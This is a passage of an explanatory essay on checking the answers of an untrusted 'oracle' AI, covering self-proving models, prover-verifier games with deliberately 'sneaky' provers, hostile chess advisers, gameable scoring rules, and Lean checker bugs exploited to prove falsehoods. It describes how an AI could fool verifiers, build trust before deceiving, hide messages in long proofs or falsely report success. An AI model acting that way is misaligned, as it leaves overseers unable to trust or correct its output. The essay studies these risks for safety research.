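Researchers have built small versions of several of these interfaces with trained models. These models are far weaker than the adversary that Christiano and his critics imagined, and the deceptive ones were trained to deceive by the experimenters. The results still provide useful evidence about how often a cooperative system fails to prove a correct answer and how well a checker performs against a model trained to fool it.

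### Models that prove their own answers

A model that scores 99% on a test may still be wrong about the one question a user cares about. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore trained models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed, handwritten verifier. They call a model β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions of the kind it will face. The verifier's guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question and every prover. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model is right on at least β − s of the questions it faces, on average.

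The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by submitting the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer. It would reject 12 because 12 does not divide 30, and it would reject 3 because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

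The model was a small version of the networks behind chatbots, with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues trained it in several ways. In the first, it imitated examples of answers with accepted proofs. In the second, after the same imitation stage, it made its own attempts, and training reinforced those the verifier accepted. In the third, the examples also showed intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task.

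| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| The same, then the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Proving an answer was much harder for the model than finding it. If operators had seen only the verifier's output, they would have received no answer from the model in the second row about 40% of the time, although it had the right answer in 97% of those cases. The model had no incentive to withhold anything. This makes it harder to detect a dishonest AI by its failures on easy problems, because an honest one can fail on them too.

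Each question has one correct answer but infinitely many valid proofs. For 84 and 30, for example, the numbers 4 and −11 also work. The verifier would therefore have to discard the proof, as it does in an NP-oracle AI.

The models trained with intermediate steps seem to have learned more than how to copy them. A model that had learned only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within those steps. Amit and colleagues calculated how often such a model could succeed for each number of steps shown in training, and every trained model did better.

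An ordinary computer can find the divisor and its proof almost instantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether models could prove answers as reliably as they find them on problems that people can't solve. The method also needs a separate model for each task and a supply of accepted proofs to start from. Where proofs are hard to find, Amit and colleagues suggest choosing a solution first and then building a problem that it solves. They warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns in how the problems were generated instead of a general way to reason.

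Training full-scale language models on a verifier's verdicts has since become common, and is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues list later uses in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But after training, such a model may give answers without proving them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that whoever checks the answer makes no mistakes.

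### A small verifier against a deceptive prover

For most questions, nobody can write a verifier by hand. In 2021, Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse proposed prover-verifier games, in which the verifier learns to check answers by playing against a prover that is also learning. They proved that the rules of the game affect which outcomes are stable, and obtained promising results on toy problems.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played the game with language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. The verifier saw the problem and a written solution, without the correct answer, and gave the solution a score. In the main experiments, it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. A single prover model played two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", depending on its instructions. Each round had two stages:

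1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds and learned to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trained against the new verifier. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions with high scores, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions with high scores.

The sneaky solutions became subtler in later rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round states that 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round repeats that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, but calculates her age by multiplying 3 by 5 instead of 3 by 3, and so reaches 75 with no arithmetic errors.

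Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to reach correct answers, it became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The game produced about half of the gain in accuracy and kept the solutions as easy to judge as the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

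They then trained new provers solely to fool the verifiers. The size of the verifier made a large difference:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Attacks still succeeded until the fourth round of training |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after the initial round, within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

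The last row is a reason for caution about using a copy of an AI to check that AI. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out that the result came instead from poor training settings for the largest and smallest verifiers.

The game needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and this experiment used a single, fairly easy set. Training also counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. The finding that people had more trouble with later sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed. The biggest gap for an oracle AI is that their definition of success only requires the verifier to withstand provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they tested this with a limited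 set of attacks. The verifier for common divisors, by contrast, withstands every possible prover.

### Splitting the solver from the explainer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) presents a successor to the game that tries to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, then learns to turn the finished solutions into a form that a weaker verifier can check. Training was stable, and the solutions became easier to follow, judged qualitatively, with no loss of accuracy. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

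Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested this division, partly for safety. A model that has to make its working notes look good to a verifier may learn to keep its real intentions out of them. With a translator, the notes can stay as they are, but the verifier reads only the translation, so the translator has to be faithful. A faithful translation exposes the solver's mistakes, while a merely persuasive one would hide them. The game in the 2026 paper is designed so that the stable outcomes are faithful translators, but a theorem about stable outcomes does not guarantee that training reaches one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own theorem, which assumes provers that can compute any function.

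Their game allows the prover one message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, studies learned verifiers that can question a larger model, including versions with several provers and zero-knowledge versions. The verifier can see the larger model's replies but not its internals. The paper compares this with a method that inspects the internals, which gives stronger guarantees but does not yet scale to problems and models of the size the paper considers. It recommends combining the two methods or letting the verifier simulate the model. Operators of a boxed AI could do either, since they have the model's weights and can run it as often as they like.

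### Chess advice from an oracle that may want the player to lose

Word problems have known answers, so the experimenters could always tell who was right. In chess, people can practice using advice they can't fully check, from programs that play far better than they do. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving a player an adviser whose goal is to make the player either win or lose. The player knows how likely each kind of adviser is but not which one is present, and the harmful kind is likely enough that following all the advice would be worse than ignoring it.

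The proposed experiment would use four programs trained by self-play: the player, the two kinds of adviser, and an opponent that does not know about the advisers. People could take the player's place later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a suggested one, so that the experimenters could measure whether the advice had any influence. The main result would be how likely a friendly adviser has to be before the player starts listening. A threshold of 40%, below which players ignored all advice, would be worse news for oracle AI than a threshold of 20%.

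Experiments could also vary the length of the adviser's message. In a position with 32 legal moves, naming one move takes 5 bits, so an adviser limited to that is a low-bandwidth oracle. A list of moves with reasons carries far more information. Reasons might help a friendly adviser explain a strange but excellent move that the player would otherwise reject. But a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can, so a longer message helps the player only if the added content includes something the player can check.

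The paper is a proposal and reports no games, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. The closest measurements give some reason for caution about long messages. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors did worst on solutions that had grown long and convoluted, and in the persuasion study, AI lost its advantage over coached experts when it was held to human speed and length. Neither experiment varied length alone.

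Miller and colleagues also describe a simpler task in which the player picks an input to a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can calculate the output for any input, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of the player's time. If the player can calculate it for only some inputs, a friendly adviser would probably recommend the best of those and pass over better ones that the player could not confirm. The hardest case is when the player can only estimate the output. Advice that looks good is then likely to be much better than it looks if the adviser is friendly, and much worse if the adviser is hostile.

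The last example shows when good advice is a reason to trust the adviser. A player must open two of many doors, one after the other, and the adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest are empty. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile one never would, because nothing it could do in the second round would make up for giving that prize away. So a player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can safely trust the second.

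Now suppose that one door hides a trap, which works only if the player opens it second and does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser will give away the great prize to gain the player's trust. Suppose there are ten doors, with prizes worth 10 and 3 and a trap worth −50. Both kinds of adviser start by naming the great prize, so the player learns nothing about the adviser by finding it. If a friendly adviser then names the small prize and a hostile one names the trap, following the second suggestion is better than picking another door only if the adviser had at least an 84% chance of being friendly at the start.

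A long record of valid proofs is weak evidence that an oracle AI's unchecked advice is honest if the AI could gain more from one piece of bad advice than it gave up by providing all those proofs.

### One-bit verdicts and full scores

An AI that makes many attempts also needs feedback from its checker. Limiting this feedback to one bit restricts the AI's input, whereas the earlier limits restricted its output. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared one-bit feedback with more detailed feedback in a small experiment.

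Park and Choi's AI agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator on a separate network, which the agent could not reach, counted sign-ups from a fixed group of imaginary visitors. The count depended on whether the site had a clear invitation to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had six attempts per run. The system kept the changes that the evaluator accepted and undid the others. Park and Choi ran each version three times, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

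| Who accepted or rejected changes | Feedback to the agent | Accepted changes that made things worse | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own claims | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the site's files | The judge's verdict | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | Verdict and scores | None, by design | 113.0 |
| The simulator | Verdict only | None, by design | 110.0 |

Withholding the scores made little difference. The three runs with only verdicts ended at 122, 104 and 104 sign-ups, and those with scores ended at 130, 117 and 92. With so few runs, a moderate benefit from the scores could easily have gone unnoticed. The result still makes sense, because the agent already had plenty of ideas and most of the benefit came from undoing bad changes to the site, for which a verdict was enough.

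In the common-divisor experiment, Amit and colleagues needed 100,000 training steps when the model could imitate complete proofs, but about four million to improve it with one-bit verdicts alone. The verdicts did not show where a failed proof had gone wrong. The model also learned only from accepted attempts, so one that never succeeded would never have improved. Verdicts seem to be enough for choosing among attempts that a capable system can already make, but inefficient for teaching it something new.

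Scores have a drawback for safety. Park and Choi point out that over a very long run, the agent could work out the simulator's scoring rule from the numbers. The rule has four weights and, in the simplest version, one constant. An agent that knew the general form of the rule and saw exact probabilities could calculate all five from five well-chosen versions of the site. In practice it would see only whole numbers of sign-ups and would need more versions. Verdicts also reveal the rule, but more slowly. By changing one feature at a time, the agent could learn which direction helps, though not by how much.

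An AI that knows the scoring rule can look for ways to score well without doing what its operators want. One such way turned up without any search. Removing the email confirmation step raised the count by 7 but let in unverified sign-ups. The simulator would accept that change every time. The judge rejected it for a sensible reason, and the experiment counted the rejection as an error. Giving shorter feedback does not correct a bad rule, though it makes the rule harder to discover.

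### Verifiers that learn and checkers that do not

The judge in Park and Choi's experiment was a capable model without access to the simulator. It read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and it was told that attractive additions can drive visitors away. It still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the improvements. When Park and Choi replaced the hidden count with five written requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text, the same judge made no mistakes. It had failed at the first task because it could not observe success, and a better judge would have had the same problem.

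Other results that Park and Choi cite fit this pattern only partly. In a 2025 benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, a model that read coding agents' work was very good at detecting cheating. But Advani (2026) tested five judges with five sets of instructions on tasks whose outcome a program could confirm. No combination reliably detected agents that falsely reported success, so a clear criterion is evidently not enough to make a judge reliable.

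A prover can learn to fool even an accurate learned verifier. In one variant of their game, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, regardless of whether the solution was correct. They ended a round once fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were right. Further rounds generally made the verifier harder to exploit, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test it against every sneaky prover. As with the NP genie's human reviewers, a low error rate is little protection against a prover that can search for the errors. A prover gains nothing by searching for errors in the common-divisor verifier, however long it searches.

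A learned verifier is attractive because it can read ordinary language. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has language models grade written proofs from 0 to 7, as a competition examiner would, and report "correct" only for full marks. Another prompt asks for the first step that is wrong or unjustified. The output is one bit, as with a formal proof-checker, but deciding whether a step is unjustified takes judgement, and a prover can learn which unjustified steps a particular verifier accepts.

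Some systems use both a model and a formal proof-checker to check work. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a program that takes a theorem in English, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", and has one model translate it into Lean, a formal language with its own proof-checker. A second model judges whether the translation preserves the meaning, and a third writes the proof. Lean catches any mistake in the proof, but if the first model mistranslates the theorem and the second misses the error, the program can prove a different theorem from the one it was given.

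A fixed checker can also examine a learned component before anyone relies on it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) trains small components, attached to language models, that answer yes-or-no questions about people by following a chain of statements. Each component passes over the statements repeatedly, and the system reads its answer after a set number of passes. For all 23 successful training runs, the paper proves that the component never gives a false yes and answers correctly however many statements there are, provided that the statements do not form a circle and the question concerns two different people. The proof assistant Lean has checked nine of these proofs.

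Five other runs failed, and the method rejected all of them. One would have passed an ordinary test, because it answered all 3,000 random examples correctly when the researchers let it run until it settled. But it needed two loops for every statement in the chain, so for chains as short as four statements, its answer was wrong when the system would read it. The test could not reveal this because it waited for the component to finish, whereas the proof had to account for the number of loops. The proofs take the component's input bits as given, so only measurement can establish how accurately the language model turns a text into those bits.

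## Machine-checked proofs and programs in practice

Lean, the proof assistant that checked nine of the proofs in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, also checked several of the best-known mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. It resembles the verifier in an NP-oracle AI, because people believe a long proof from an untrusted source only once a program has accepted it. The main difference is that AI companies usually publish the proof, while the verifier in an NP-oracle AI discards it. Their results therefore give some idea of how much people gain from knowing that a proof is valid and how much more they gain from reading it.

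### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", one can write a function that takes a pair (p, q) and returns (q, p). Lean confirms that q proves Q and p proves P, so the new pair has the right type. A long proof combines many such steps, and a program can check each one.

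Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean uses a small trusted component, the kernel, to check every proof. Everything outside the kernel, including an AI model, can search for a proof by any method. If the resulting proof contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it.

Writing formal proofs used to take people years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at 500,000 lines and about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, and checking one of that size takes a powerful computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, describes how the writer ran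 out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones, whose authors may be trying to mislead the user. It describes four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
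|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the proof in the editor | The theorem follows from the files it uses | Those files may contain gaps or false axioms |
| List the axioms | Finds unfinished proofs and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones | Hostile code may have added theorems that the kernel never checked |
| Check the stored proofs again | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | Hostile code may have changed what the statement means, or taken over the computer |
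| Use the tool "comparator" | Isolates the hostile code and compares the theorem with a separate copy of the statement | The statement, the logic, the kernel, comparator or the isolation may be faulty |

The last level comes close to the design of an NP-oracle AI. The operators write the statement to be proved themselves. Comparator assembles the submitted proof in a sealed-off part of the computer and exports it as plain data, which cannot run as a program. The kernel then checks the data outside the sealed area, and comparator confirms that the proved statement is the one the operators wrote.

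### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

No kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample.

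This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture as "for every even n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0". In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so any primes p and q larger than n satisfy the equation, and an AI could prove the statement in a few lines. The verifier would correctly release a yes, and the operators would think they had settled a famous open problem.

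Some theorems take thousands of lines just to state. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena Project knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. It regarded the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable for errors like the one in the Fermat example, which a proof rules out, but a proof makes errors like the one in the Goldbach example more likely to go unnoticed.

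A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, the code for around 38 of those 290 does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the risk is that readers will assume it did. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error.

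Mathlib, Lean's main library, reduces the risk because people review its definitions. By Hales's count, it holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise the rest of mathematics, but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. A reviewed library lets the operators of an oracle AI state a question in terms that the AI did not write.

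### Flaws in the checker

Lean's kernel had serious bugs in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. The bug let hostile code make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows. Comparator blocked the attack because it worked only if the hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel.

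It did not block the next one. On 25 July, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited another kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even against comparator, so a boxed AI that knew of it could have obtained a yes to any question.

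The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers. One of them, nanoda, did not share the kernel's bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. Independent checkers protect very well against honest mistakes, because one mistake is unlikely to get past all of them, but they are weaker against an author who can study each checker and combine their flaws.

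Breitner's answer was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That formal proof relies on set theory, so it assumes that ordinary mathematics is consistent, but it removes most of the reasons to distrust the code. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. This is reassuring about current systems, but it is little evidence of what an AI would do if it wanted to get a false answer past its operators. The two July bugs suggest that AI can help find bugs that would let it do so.

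### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the form of SAT in which each clause contains three variables or their negations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that, for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude wrote 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) and found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm also counts a formula's solutions.

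In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's version, for a formula with m clauses, as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O notation hides constants. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but either bound refutes the hypothesis, because for every positive c, its exponent is below cn when n is large enough.

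This type of algorithm becomes faster only when the number of variables is enormous. Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. With 2¹⁶ = 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4/4 = n, which is no better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Reducing the exponent to n/2 takes 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) compares this type of algorithm with the best existing ones. Counting only the main terms of the running time, it finds no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

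The theoretical gain does not extend to every NP problem either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n² variables, a running time slightly better than 2 to the power n² is still far worse than 2ⁿ. Even increasing the number of variables by a factor of log n can be too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solutions must form a connected network, for which a natural translation needs about n log n variables. The new algorithm saves a factor of only about √log n / log log n in the exponent, which is not enough to offset the extra variables.

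Fortnow reports a consequence, observed by Bernardo Subercaseaux, for questions whose certificates a standard theoretical computer can check in T steps. All such questions can be answered in 2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T) steps, which for very large T is better than the obvious 2^O(T). One example is "Does this theorem have a proof that the checker accepts within a million steps?" But for T = 1,000,000 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about 18 million, so the method would be much slower than trying every certificate. A fast NP oracle would still require P to equal NP, which remains an open question.

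A bare yes to "Is the hypothesis false?" would have been very useful to theorists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on it. Each says that some problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. From a yes, researchers would have learned that these results had lost their support, but not what to assume instead. Brunner and colleagues propose an older and weaker assumption, which rules out only 3-SAT algorithms with running times such as 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹. They consider it still plausible and prove that the usual method of deriving hardness results still works with it. That choice is easier to defend when people can see how the new algorithm works and how far it falls short of such a running time.

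A yes, meaning that a faster method exists, in a sense also gives people an algorithm. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that running all possible programs side by side, with more time for the shorter ones, finds satisfying assignments as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. His procedure would therefore match the faster method up to that factor. But the factor doubles with every bit of the unknown program's length, and for a program of 10,000 bits it is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

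Most later work used the content. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler, somewhat slower versions. A month later, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof after using ChatGPT extensively to study the problem. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) applies the idea to interactive proofs, where the honest prover's workload had been the main obstacle to proving a "no" answer. Given the crossover points, this is unlikely to help a real prover soon.

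A follow-up paper, *Lowered crossover points*, adapts the algorithm to count how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, which refutes a further hypothesis about 3-SAT. It also notes that this second refutation already follows from the first by a known theorem. A yes-or-no answer about the first hypothesis would therefore have been enough to refute the second, if someone had thought to apply the theorem.

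### Security proofs for existing software

A bare yes is most clearly useful when the question is about something people already have, such as software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

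The bounds matter as much as the number of libraries. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a machine. As with the 64-bit multiplier, no feasible amount of testing could rule out errors on all of those inputs.

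The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library differently from the test programs. It also doesn't rule out wrong answers that involve no memory error. These limits help make the claim provable. They also make it much narrower than the general claim that a program is safe, which no verifier can settle for every program.

Someone who uses one of these libraries only needs to know whether the proof passed the check. They already have the code, and most users would learn nothing from the proof, so a verifier could discard it after checking it with almost no loss. An untrusted AI would be well suited to producing these proofs, since a yes from the verifier is reliable. If no answer comes, the user is no worse off than before, provided that they don't take the silence as a sign of a flaw.

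That changes when the library has a bug. In some cases, Claude had to patch the code before it could prove anything. Confirming only that some corrected version of the library is free of memory errors is nearly useless, because the user needs the corrected version. The patch is also new code from the AI, and even if it is proved free of memory errors, it could still contain a back door. The operators would have to read the patch, or ask for the shortest one that meets a much fuller specification.

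Most programmers rely on tests instead of proofs, and tests can also reject correct programs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge whether AI models have successfully repaired real software. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this if, for example, it requires an error message whose exact wording the task never specified.

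Honest failures already make it hard to spot an oracle AI that is holding back, and a verifier like this would add to them. If operators get used to blaming the tests, they may also start accepting work that the tests were right to reject.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis delivered

Yudkowsky's dialogue about a provability oracle used the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a yes answer that would not save the world. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician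 just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had reviewed it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
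3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including con-leche and another checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The release's five theorems, which also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

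This is close to the best case for a verified yes. People had written the statement before the proof existed, the statement was short enough to review, and the checkers were as good as any available, so nobody had to read the proof or trust its author.

The yes had immediate consequences within mathematics, because many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error below √x × ln x / (8π), for all x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that guarantees about the first 46 digits of the answer. A reliable yes was enough to make Schoenfeld's result and others like it unconditional, without the certificate.

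But most mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, so the proof mostly confirmed what they believed. The practical effect was also small, since anyone who needed such an estimate could already use the formula and accept the slight risk that it was wrong. Bob was right that the answer would do little to end the danger from unsafe AI, which is the dialogue's standard.

After the certification, much of the effort went into making the proof understandable. By 22 November, two days after the release, Rubinstein had a readable 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in the language of classical number theory but does not prove any of them outright. The Lean proof was complete, but nobody had read it yet. A shortened version followed on 25 November.

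*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first, by far the hardest, places an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second uses this limit to show that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2, so they must all lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method needs the details of the first stage, which are in the Lean code.

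Extracting a proof this long bit by bit would have been impractical. At 50 characters per line, 17 million lines come to about 6.8 billion bits. Extracting one bit per second would take more than 200 years, and the verifier would have to check a new proof for nearly every yes. Christiano's faster method would work only if the AI could find proofs that met the random constraints.

Taking the proof as the AI wrote it has the opposite problem. A text this size gives an untrusted author enormous room for hidden messages, which the checkers don't detect. The certification protected people's computers, because the checks ran on an exported copy that could not run as a program, but it did not protect the people and AI models that later read the code for ideas. Nobody had a particular reason to worry about Claude's proof, but using the same procedure with a hostile AI would give up most of the protection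 that the one-bit limit provides.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on the same problem, in which an employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and Anthropic later produced a Lean version that passed comparator. An NP-oracle AI given the same question would have returned nothing. Its operators would have learned of the better bound only by asking about it, which they had no reason to do.

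### A short counterexample, and what solutions are for

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, was short enough to read, unlike the Riemann proof. The conjecture concerned maps defined by polynomials, such as one that sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

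Anyone can check such a counterexample with ordinary algebra. One calculation shows that the determinant is constant, and another shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Fortune (2026) reported Buzzard's account that somebody had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up.

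This is the pattern that an NP-oracle AI needs, with a hard search and a short certificate. A bare yes to "Is there a counterexample?" would have ended decades of attempts to prove the conjecture, but getting the full solution would take little extra work here. If the polynomials fit into 1,000 characters, operators could extract them with at most 8,000 questions, and an AI that proved each no could not choose which counterexample they got. The polynomials also gave mathematicians something to study, as Tao's title suggests.

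Buzzard told Fortune at the time that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The Riemann proof made that judgement out of date four months later. His explanation still helps to show why the checker was so important, since Lean rejects any proof that has such gaps.

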